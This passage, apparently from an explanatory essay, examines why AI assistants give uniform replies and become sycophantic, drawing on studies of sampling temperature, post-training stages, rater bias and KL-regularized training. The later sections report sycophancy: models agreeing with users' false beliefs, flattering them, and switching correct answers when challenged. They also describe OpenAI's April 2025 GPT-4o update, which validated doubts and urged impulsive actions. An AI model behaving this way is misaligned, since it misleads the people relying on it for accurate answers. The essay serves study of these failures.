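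Sampling also has a setting called temperature that can bring back the problem of stock replies. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower one makes likely choices even more likely. To apply a temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If, for simplicity, it did this to whole replies instead of single words, "I don't know" in the example of the 100 people would rise from 20% of replies to 47% at a temperature of 0.7, and to 83% at 0.5. A developer who lowers the temperature to avoid strange replies will also get more stock ones.

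People still write stock replies, so neither a larger model nor random sampling would remove them from an imitating model's output. A better imitator reproduces people's clichés more accurately, at about the rate people use them. If an assistant gives stock replies more often than people do in the same situation, the most likely causes are its sampling settings or something in its post-training.

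## At which stage do today's assistants become uniform?

The chatbots of 2015 gave the same reply to many different prompts. Today's assistants usually give a reply that fits the prompt, but each assistant gives much the same reply every time it is asked, and competing assistants give much the same one too. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The largest group of answers were variations on "time is a river".

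The researchers also tried 100 questions that have many acceptable answers, adapted from what people had asked chatbots. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Two models from different companies, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues did not establish the cause. The possible causes they list include the pretraining text, post-training and contamination by text that other models wrote.

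### Measuring sameness

Counting different words, as researchers did with the early chatbots, misses replies that express one idea in different words. Researchers now usually compare embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

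Here a and b are the embeddings of two replies, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. The result is 1 for identical replies and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Fifty replies make 1,225 pairs, and the model's score on that prompt is the average result over all pairs. Subtracting this average from 1 gives a measure of output diversity.

Jiang and colleagues found that a model's replies to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Replies to different questions scored 0.1 to 0.2.

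The last figure makes the others look more striking than they are, because any two sensible replies to one question share a subject and some vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer comparison in the same data by taking pairs of replies that answered the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. A score of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two replies say the same thing. Still, pairs of replies from one model passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

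Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of replies from 43 of the models in the original study, and in 80% of replies from 15 mostly newer models. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it exaggerates the general pattern. But the newer models' replies had an average similarity of 0.805 across all 12 topics, so the problem persists.

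Neither team has human answers to compare with the models' answers. People have likened time to a river since antiquity, and a model that does so may be imitating them well. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with hired writers but did not use the results, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### What each stage removed from Olmo 3

Most companies don't release copies of a model from each stage of its training, but the Allen Institute for AI published them for its Olmo 3 models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 copies of the 7-billion-parameter version. They belong to three lines that share a base model:

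- Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. In supervised fine-tuning, it copied about 2.3 million demonstrations from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- Instruct answers directly. It copied about 2.2 million demonstrations from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero had no demonstrations or preference learning and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

Think and Instruct both went on to preference learning with DPO, then to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 replies to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about values. They compared only the final answers, without Think's written reasoning. The table shows how much each stage changed the replies' diversity of meaning, measured with embeddings, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

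| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference learning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for the largest loss of variety in each of the first two lines. Since it is a form of mimicry, most of the loss in these models came from copying rather than from a trainer's approval. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's large drop to its two teachers, whose replies were probably much alike, so a model that copied them well would have a narrow range too.

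The 38% figure for Instruct is easy to misread, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already been fine-tuned and had only 38% of the base model's diversity. Training on more varied demonstrations raised this to 62%. One round of supervised fine-tuning therefore removed diversity and the next restored some of it, which suggests that the demonstrations matter more than the method.

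Preference learning removed over a third of the diversity Instruct still had, but only about a tenth of Think's, which had less left at that point.

RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that rewarding the replies a trainer likes does little harm, because its rewards came mostly from automatic checks on mathematics, code and instruction-following. RL-Zero was also a much weaker assistant, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Checkable rewards can also reduce a model's diversity. On those same problems, Instruct lost another 37% of the base model's diversity during reinforcement learning, and *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) cites several other studies in which reinforcement learning made replies more alike.

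All these figures come from sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely words. The developers recommend 1.0 for the base model, so the percentages might differ in ordinary use.

Over training, Olmo's stories became more varied in wording but more alike in meaning. A measure of different words and phrases, adjusted for length, rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score uses the similarity between replies to calculate an effective number of different ones. For 16 replies, it ranges from 1 if they are all the same to 16 if they have nothing in common. On stories, the base model scored 6.9 and Think about 2.6.

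A fourth measure checks whether sentences in one reply support or contradict those in another. By that measure, Think's stories still differed from one another. The stories may have shared themes and moods more than events, and embeddings cannot easily distinguish these kinds of similarity.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning made Think's answers so similar, by having Think answer without it. Accuracy fell, by as much as 32 percentage points on some tasks, but the answers were generally no more varied.

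### Was the favourite there already?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that uniformity starts earlier, in a base model that already favours certain answers, and that supervised fine-tuning reveals and strengthens these preferences.

They began by measuring the average similarity of replies to the 100 open questions from *Artificial Hivemind* after each stage of post-training.

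| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that all four models had converged before preference learning began. The evidence for this is more convincing for Olmo than for Tülu. After supervised fine-tuning, the Tülu models scored about the same as replies that Schaeffer and colleagues found to have different ideas, using the same embedding model and some of the same questions. The comparison is rough because those replies came from other models, but it suggests that much of Tülu's uniformity developed during preference learning.

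In the main experiment, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general demonstrations and 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [something]". The metaphors avoided the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and the comparisons that the model might favour for those topics. The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 metaphors about each test topic.

Learning the format was enough to make the model favour certain comparisons. It most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map, while its metaphors for hope were more varied. On average, the most common comparison appeared in 39% of the metaphors for its topic. None of these comparisons was in the fine-tuning examples, so the model must have learned them in pretraining.

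The researchers next added one metaphor for each test topic to the training examples. When they added the model's existing favourite, its average share rose from 39% to 69%. When they added the sixth most common comparison, it still appeared in only 1% to 12% of metaphors. Even after 14 passes through the training examples, the model did not adopt an implausible metaphor that described time as a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon. It did not adopt food metaphors for the other four topics either.

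Fortier and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. Their follow-up weakens this claim, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor when the training set contained five to seven copies, less than 1% of that small set. Developers fine-tune on millions of demonstrations, where an idea could easily recur thousands of times, though nobody has tested whether learning depends on the number of copies or on their proportion.

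A base model can also become uniform without further training. Fortier and colleagues had three base models continue the words "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Llama's continuations were varied, and included a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before those words, 87% of Llama's continuations used a river, while 85% of Olmo 3's and 76% of Qwen3's used a thief. This fits the suggestion by Marks and colleagues that a base model can already play the assistant.

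Other prompts changed how strongly the base model converged. Llama completed "time is" with a river 82% of the time after three familiar metaphors, and 27% of the time after three less conventional ones. Both results are good imitation, since the next metaphor in a list is probably about as conventional as those before it.

The source of the base models' favourites is less clear. People's own clichés are one likely source, but Fortier and colleagues report from a preliminary analysis that frequency in the pretraining text does not predict the favourites by itself. Another possible source is text by earlier assistants, which is now common on the web. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) counted phrases typical of AI writing in the output of 13 models. A base model, Llama 3.1 8B, used "delve into" the most, about 178 times as often as it appears in a large sample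 of human text. If base models have learned from assistants' text, some of the uniformity that seems to come from pretraining may have started in another model's post-training.

Mahapatra also concludes that post-training does not increase such habits, since none of four comparisons between a base model and its fine-tuned version showed a statistically significant difference. But the habits became between 138% and 1,194% more frequent in three of the four pairs, so the study may have been too small to detect the effect.

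### Do the two accounts conflict?

Karouzos and colleagues blame the demonstrations for the loss of diversity, while Fortier and colleagues blame pretraining. Their experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Karouzos and colleagues | Fortier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 15 varied tasks | Metaphors on five topics, plus 100 open questions |
| Temperature | 0.6 | 1.0 |
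| Fine-tuning examples | Over 2 million | About 1,000 in the metaphor experiments |
| Main measure | Diversity of meaning compared with the base model | Share of the most common metaphor |

Both accounts can be true of the same model, because pretraining can give it a favourite answer and fine-tuning can then reduce the variety around it. Suppose a base model treats "Write a metaphor about time" as a school exercise 30% of the time, and as part of a poem, a joke or something else the other 70%. It compares time to a river in 90% of the exercises and 10% of the other texts, which makes 34% overall. If fine-tuning then teaches the model to treat every prompt as an exercise, the river's share rises to 90%, even if no demonstration mentioned a river. Starting the base model's prompt with "Sure! Happy to help." may have a similar effect, because it indicates what kind of text the model is continuing.

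This cannot be the whole explanation, because post-training sometimes changes the most common metaphor. With the assistant-style opening, the Olmo 3 7B base model most often described time as a thief. Fortier and colleagues print one sample metaphor from each of its three later stages, and all three describe time as a river. Three samples are very few, but they also found that the most common metaphor sometimes changed between Llama's base model and its finished assistant.

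Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, asked whether supervised fine-tuning has to make a model uniform. They measured the chance that two independent replies to one prompt are the same, which they call the collision probability. In the earlier example of 100 people, 20 said "I don't know" and 80 each gave a different answer. The collision probability for their answers is:

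0.20² + 80 × 0.01² = 0.048

Software that always picks the likeliest reply has a collision probability of 1, about 21 times as high. A perfect imitator that picks replies at random according to their probabilities has the same value as the people. Skobelev and colleagues proved a limit on how far a less than perfect imitator can stray:

|model's collision probability − people's collision probability| ≤ √KL

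KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, now averaged over people's replies. It equals the model's imitation loss on those replies minus the lowest possible loss. Imitation training pushes this excess toward zero, and at zero the model must be exactly as varied as the people it copies. The limit is loose in practice. With an excess of only 0.01, the collision probability in the example could still be as high as 0.148, three times the human value.

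The researchers then fine-tuned four small assistants on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each model answered as a member of a particular demographic group. Before this training, three of the four were too uniform, with collision probabilities typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as high as those of the real respondents. After about 3,000 human answers, the typical ratio for all four models was within 10% of 1, the human level, on every survey.

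Fine-tuning did not always make models steadily more varied. Qwen3.5-2B started close to the human level of uniformity, but a small amount of fine-tuning made it more than twice as uniform as people on one survey before it recovered. On programming problems, two models started with more varied solutions than human programmers, and fine-tuning made them less varied. Stories or advice might need far more human examples than surveys, whose answers come from a short list of options.

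Skobelev and colleagues show that imitation can raise or lower diversity, depending on what the model copies and how much. This agrees with the Olmo results, in which demonstrations from two teachers reduced the model's diversity and a broader set increased it again. Fortier and colleagues are probably right that pretraining supplies many of the favourites, but the fine-tuning data seems to determine how strongly a model sticks to them, and enough repetition can add new ones.

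### Do base models behave more like people?

If post-training moves a model away from the people it learned to imitate, a base model should predict what people do better than its post-trained version does. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They used Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments containing nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants, and measured each model's imitation loss on these responses.

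The base model predicted people better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison. The differences were small, with an average standardized effect of 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason, both below the 0.2 that psychologists conventionally call a small effect. But the gap has grown. In Alibaba's Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.16 for Qwen3.5, even though the base models were getting better at predicting people.

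Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models' top answers matched people's choices less often than base models' top answers did. Overconfidence alone should not lower this match rate, so post-training had apparently also changed which answers the models preferred. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning, and the researchers suggest that training for correct reasoning overwrites the human biases that a base model has learned.

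Post-training does not always have this effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on responses from an earlier version of the collection, became better at predicting people, even in experiments outside its training data. Like the survey results, this suggests that what the model copies matters more than further training itself.

### Can a uniform assistant still give another answer?

An assistant that prefers one answer may still be able to give others on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) therefore studies two kinds of narrowing. "Default collapse" means that a model nearly always takes one view when nobody has asked for a particular one. "Steerability loss" means that the model also becomes worse at taking another view when asked.

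The researchers used everyday decisions in which both choices are reasonable but reflect different cultural values, such as individual freedom and loyalty to a group. In separate runs, they trained models to favour one side using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. All three methods caused default collapse, even when the model had initially leaned the other way. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions well before they had seen every training example once. This is further evidence that fine-tuning can create a preference as well as reveal an existing one.

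With more training, the models also became worse at choosing the other side when told to. They could have been refusing, or have lost track of which answer belonged to which side. Dierking and colleagues tested this by asking the models which of two answers expressed a given view. On most of the questions where a model failed to choose the other side, it also failed to identify the matching answer, so refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

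Further training taught the models only to recognize which answer matched a view. This restored much of their ability to take the other side and left their default preference mostly unchanged. A model can therefore have a strong default and still be able to depart from it.

The training in this experiment was deliberately one-sided, while ordinary post-training mixes many aims, so commercial assistants have probably lost less diversity. Karouzos and colleagues' results for Think are still worrying, because its replies to one set of prompts about values and contested topics were 78% less diverse in meaning than the base model's.

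### Fewer wrong answers or fewer good ones?

Developers want some kinds of variety to disappear. An assistant asked 16 times to solve the same equation should give the same number each time. Karouzos and colleagues separated this useful narrowing from the loss of good answers by measuring diversity twice, first among all 16 replies and then among only the correct ones. The table shows how much of the diversity loss remained when they counted only correct replies.

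| Task | Share of the loss found among correct replies |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions about format | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Completing Python functions (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

Most of the variety lost in programming was among incorrect solutions, but in mathematics more than half of the lost variety was among correct ones and might have been useful.

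One use for that variety is voting, in which the software samples several solutions and takes the most common answer. An Olmo RL-Zero model and an Olmo Think model that had to answer without reasoning each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt. Voting among 16 attempts raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 percentage points but the Think model's by only 7. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were twice as diverse as the Think model's.

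Variety also helps when a program can check each attempt. On the function-completion task, Think solved 88% of the problems on the first try and Instruct solved 81%, but with 16 tries Instruct solved 98% and Think 96%.

Voting can lower accuracy if a model's most common answer is wrong. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, it did so for every model that Karouzos and colleagues tested.

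Stories have no correct answer, so the researchers used a language model to judge them. Stories by Think and Instruct beat the base model's more than 97% of the time, despite their lack of variety. RL-Zero's stories were about as varied as the base model's but won only about half of their comparisons. The judge compared individual stories, so its verdicts couldn't reflect how similar a model's next 15 stories would be to the first. Think would probably suit a parent who wants one bedtime story better, but a teacher whose 30 pupils all used it for the same homework would soon notice how alike their stories were.

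## Does a trainer's approval make replies more generic?

Copying demonstrations accounted for most of the Olmo 3 assistants' loss of variety, but preference learning then removed more than a third of what the Instruct line had left. People may prefer familiar replies. Training on approval may also concentrate a model on its best-scoring reply, whether or not that reply is familiar.

### How people give feedback

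Parents' approval depends more on what a child means than on how the child says it. In *Derivational Complexity and Order of Acquisition in Child Speech*, Brown and Hanlon (1970) examined transcripts of three children talking with their parents at home. They compared sentences that parents approved, using words such as "That's right", to sentences that parents disapproved, and found that grammar made no difference. When Eve said "He a girl" about her mother, her mother answered "That's right". When Sarah said "There's the animal farmhouse", her mother corrected her because the building was a lighthouse.

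People often ask an assistant a question because they don't know the answer, so they are less able to reward the truth than Sarah's mother, who could see the lighthouse.

People also use rewards to guide what a learner does next. Thomaz and Breazeal (2008), in *Teachable Robots*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it rewards between −1 and +1. The instructions said that a reward attached to an object was feedback on what the robot had just done with it, but most people also rewarded objects the robot had not yet touched, as hints. About 70% of rewards were positive. The robot learned faster when people had a separate way to point it towards an object, which supports Turing's proposal for a second, "unemotional" channel.

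In *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) had people train a virtual dog to cross a garden without walking on the flowers. People praised each step in the right direction, including steps back onto the path after a mistake. A program that maximized its rewards could exploit this by repeatedly leaving the path and returning to it. The researchers concluded that people meant their rewards as messages for the dog to interpret.

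A reward model treats ratings given as encouragement as evidence of quality. Asking raters to choose between two replies reduces this problem because they can't praise both, whereas a thumbs-up button lets them praise everything.

Raters also disagree with one another about 30% of the time in the projects that Korbak and colleagues cite. Some of this disagreement may arise because individual raters are inconsistent. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people rated four conversations from 0 to 100 and also ranked them. The highest-rated conversation came first in the ranking only 69% of the time. Excluding ties, the ratings and rankings put about 79% of pairs in the same order.

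Unlike random disagreement, a taste that raters share does not average out. Skobelev and colleagues note that such effects persist however much preference data developers collect.

### A bonus for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters share a taste for familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They draw on psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge easily processed text as truer and better. They measure a reply's familiarity by the probability a base model gives it, since a base model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

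Suppose a rater's reward is the reply's real quality plus a bonus for familiarity:

reward(y) = quality(y) + a × log p₀(y)

Here p₀(y) is the old model's probability of writing reply y, and a is the strength of the bias. Under a KL penalty of strength b, the best model multiplies each old probability by exp(reward / b). The bonus contributes exp(a log p₀(y) / b) to this, which is the same as p₀(y) raised to the power a/b. Combining it with the old probability gives:

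new probability ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + a/b) × exp(quality(y) / b)

If two replies are equally good, the last factor cancels out and only the power matters. Suppose the old model told a familiar joke 60% of the time and an equally good, less familiar one 40% of the time, and a/b is 4, which makes the power 5. The new probabilities are in the ratio 0.60⁵ to 0.40⁵, or about 88% to 12%. The model now tells the familiar joke about seven times as often as the other, even though the raters only slightly preferred it.

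This is the same operation as lowering the temperature, except that training builds it into the model. When a equals b, the power is 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5.

Quality can still outweigh familiarity. In the earlier example of 100 people, "I don't know" starts out 20 times as likely as any particular informative answer. An informative answer overtakes it only if its quality is higher by more than (a + b) × log 20. When b is 0.1, that gap is 0.3 with no typicality bias (a = 0) and 1.5 when a is 0.4. Typicality bias therefore matters most for jokes, stories and other requests with many equally good answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about cars, it gave the same one each time, about a flat tyre and a fork in the road.

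To check whether raters have this bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a collection of replies that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they found that the reply to which a base model gave a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated a at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. A reply that was more typical by one standard deviation had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful.

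They also tested four other preference collections with five base models. The preferred reply was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the pairs were not matched for correctness, and good replies may be more predictable than bad ones. Also, in one of the collections, GPT-4 judged the replies instead of people.

Matching replies on correctness also leaves some differences in quality. A clumsy or confusing reply is improbable, and a rater has good reason to find it less helpful, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for clear writing.

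The estimate of 0.57 also can't be put directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured each reply's average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole reply. For two replies of 100 tokens each, an effect of 0.57 on the average equals only 0.0057 on the total. With b at 0.1, the power would then be 1.06, and the two jokes would go from 60% and 40% to about 61% and 39%. With b at 0.001, the power would be 6.7 and the split about 94% to 6%. The data does contain a small bias, but how much it narrows the range of long replies depends heavily on the penalty.

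Typicality bias also cannot explain every change in what assistants prefer. When replies are equally good, the bias raises their probabilities to a power, which makes the most likely reply even more likely but never moves another reply into first place. In Fortier and colleagues' experiments, however, post-training sometimes changed which metaphor the model used most.

### Why training can favour a single reply

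Approval can narrow a model even if raters have no taste for the familiar. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what a model would do if training succeeded completely. They compared how often the best possible model would write two replies, y₁ and y₂:

p(y₁) / p(y₂) = (p₀(y₁) / p₀(y₂)) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / b)

Suppose the old model was equally likely to write either of two replies, and one scores 0.1 higher. With b at 0.001, which the researchers describe as a common setting, the higher-scoring reply becomes exp(100) times as likely as the other, a number with 44 digits. A reward model gives nearly every reply a slightly different score, so one reply will almost always score slightly higher than the rest. If training reached this optimum, the model would write almost nothing but that reply.

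Equal rewards cause a different problem. An automatic checker gives every correct solution the same score, so the exponential equals 1 and the ratio between two correct solutions' probabilities doesn't change. If one was 15 times rarer than the other before training, it stays 15 times rarer, whatever the size of the penalty.

When both the rewards and the old probabilities differ, one exact setting of b makes the two replies equally likely. In one of the researchers' simulations, the first reply had a reward of 0.75 and the second a reward of 1, but the old model wrote the first nearly seven times as often. The two replies are equally likely at b = 0.132. At 0.15 the first is still more likely, and at 0.10 the second is almost twice as likely as the first. At 0.01 the second is about ten billion times as likely. So the model would use both good replies only within a narrow range of settings.

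GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the usual objective often moves training toward a distribution with nearly all the probability on one reply or one group of similar replies. In practice, training usually stops well before reaching that distribution, which is probably why assistants' replies still vary as much as they do.

The process of training a model towards its target can also make its replies less varied. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward pushes a model towards a single outcome, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

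The policy gradient can make replies more generic because common replies get more updates, as "Hi there!" did in the father's scoring. Suppose a model writes one good joke 30% of the time, an equally good one 10% of the time and a bad one the rest of the time. If both good jokes earn the same reward, the first one's score rises three times as fast. The gap between their scores widens even though no trainer preferred the first joke.

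These mathematical results explain why an assistant repeats itself, but they don't imply that the reply it repeats will be bland. A model could settle on one brilliant, unusual story and tell it to every user. Whether it settles on a cliché instead depends on what its trainers reward and what the old model was likely to write.

### When approval rewards specific replies

PRISM-X provides direct evidence about what people reward. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated replies from 21 language models. The researchers used these ratings to train two versions of an existing assistant, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with DPO. One version learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other, a personalized version, also learned a short code for each person.

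In 2025, 530 of the same people returned. Each talked to four assistants without knowing which was which: the two new versions, the unmodified assistant, and one that received a written description of the person. They chose their own topics within four broad areas, such as something controversial or their emotional wellbeing.

People preferred the models trained on ratings. When they judged only the first reply, they chose the personalized model 32% of the time, the model trained on everyone's ratings 29%, the unmodified assistant 22%, and the one with the written description 18%.

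GPT-5.4 then scored the replies from 1 to 10 on four traits. Specificity meant giving concrete content tailored to the user rather than platitudes. Sycophancy meant agreeing too much, flattering the user and avoiding disagreement. The table shows how training on ratings changed each trait, and how many points a one-point increase in that trait added to people's ratings, with the other traits and reply length held constant.

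| Trait | Change after training on ratings (1–10 scale) | Effect on people's ratings (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.3 |
| Acting like a friend | +0.63 | +1.1 |
| Taking a clear position | −0.11 | None detected |

Specificity had the largest effect on people's ratings, and training on approval made replies more specific. We would expect the opposite if approval simply produced stock replies. People in this experiment rated platitudes lower, even though platitudes are familiar and easy to read.

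The result is limited because the unmodified assistant had already been through Meta's own preference training, so the experiment measures only the effect of more approval. The evidence about ratings is also correlational, and a program scored the traits.

Some of the extra specificity may also have come from length, since longer replies have more room for detail, as well as for padding. The models trained on ratings wrote first replies about 71 characters longer than the other two, and the odds that a person would choose a reply rose 57% with each additional 100 characters. Once the researchers allowed for length, the advantage of the version trained on everyone's ratings shrank considerably.

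Kirk and colleagues also did not measure how similar a model's replies were to one another. A reply can be concrete and suit the prompt well but still be the same reply everyone gets. For example, two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

The evidence suggests that approval reduces replies that would fit any prompt, because people notice them, but can increase how often everyone gets the same good reply. Approval doesn't discourage this repetition, since each person sees only their own conversation and cannot tell that thousands of others got the same reply.

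Combining many people's tastes might also make an assistant bland, since a reply that nobody dislikes could beat one that some people love. PRISM-X offers only modest support for this. Compared with the unmodified assistant, people rated the personalized model 5.8 points higher and the model trained on everyone's ratings 4.3 points higher. Most of the benefit came from shared preferences, although the personalized model relied on what people had liked two years earlier.

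### How approval encourages agreement

The table also shows sycophancy, the other well-known result of training on approval. A sycophantic model tends to agree with users, flatter them or avoid correcting them, even when they are wrong. Sycophancy differs from giving stock replies because it depends closely on the prompt, so two users with opposite opinions can each be told they are right. The praise is often stock, though, since "What a great question!" suits almost any question.

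Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on approval makes a model agree more. They considered prompts in which the user has stated a false belief and the model either agrees or corrects it. For the best model under a KL penalty:

new agreement rate − old agreement rate = q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here q is the old model's rate of agreement, m₁ is the average of exp(reward / b) over its agreeing replies, m₀ is the same average over its corrections, and Z is the average over all its replies. Agreement therefore increases when m₁ is greater than m₀.

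This can happen even if corrections score better on average. Suppose a model agrees 30% of the time, and every correction gets a reward of 0.5. Nine in ten agreeing replies get 0, but one in ten is so charming that it gets 2, so agreeing replies average 0.2. With a strong penalty, at b = 2, the agreement rate falls slightly, to 28%. With a weaker one, at b = 0.5, it rises to 50%, because the exponential gives the few charming replies far more weight than the others. A developer who checked only the average rewards would expect agreement to fall.

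The factor q(1 − q) is small if the old model almost always agreed or almost never did. If the model in the example had agreed only 1% of the time, the weaker penalty would have raised this to about 2%. The effect is therefore fairly small for a model that is confident of the facts before feedback.

Shapira and colleagues argue that optimization can amplify a bias but doesn't create one, so the preference for agreement has to come from the rewards. They show that if raters favour replies that affirm the user's view, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to do the same. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and predicted whether the trained model would agree more.

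Replacing the human raters with a language model may not help. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant, and sycophantic replies appealed to the simulated users about as much as to the real ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy involved an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

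OpenAI had been training its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the replies. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can make sycophancy worse.

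OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The standard test results looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. The company then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. User approval was unlikely to reveal the problem because it had helped cause it.

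By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about a day. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

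OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own mistake, not an experiment. The company changed several things at once and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change that signal caused.

### Is approval the only source of sycophancy?

Later measurements complicate the idea that approval creates sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from five families, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions that the model could already answer correctly.

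In one test, researchers put a false claim, such as "I think the answer is B", before the question. They measured the right answer's lead over the wrong one without the claim, as a difference in log probability, and how much the claim reduced that lead. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and the wrong one 10%, the lead is log 8, or about 2.1. The model changes its answer only if the claim reduces the lead by more than that.

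Base models already gave such claims more weight when they came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong, and the assistants made from them ranked the sources in nearly the same order. Post-training made the models' typical lead two to twenty times as large. An assistant may therefore change its answer less often than its base model does, even while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

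In the second test, the user responded to the model's correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that the researchers could test mostly kept their answers. The post-trained models gave up more than half of their lowest-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. When the user suggested a specific wrong answer instead, the post-trained models switched to it between 61% and 100% of the time.

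This habit of giving in was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference learning. In the Tülu 3 family, the fine-tuned model gave in most often and preference learning reduced the habit, but in the OLMo 2 family each later stage made it worse. A model can therefore learn this kind of sycophancy by copying, without a trainer's approval. This may be because users in the demonstrations object mostly when the assistant has made a mistake, but Yao and colleagues did not identify which part of the training was responsible. Their main tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and only two turns of conversation, so the results might differ for larger assistants and longer arguments.

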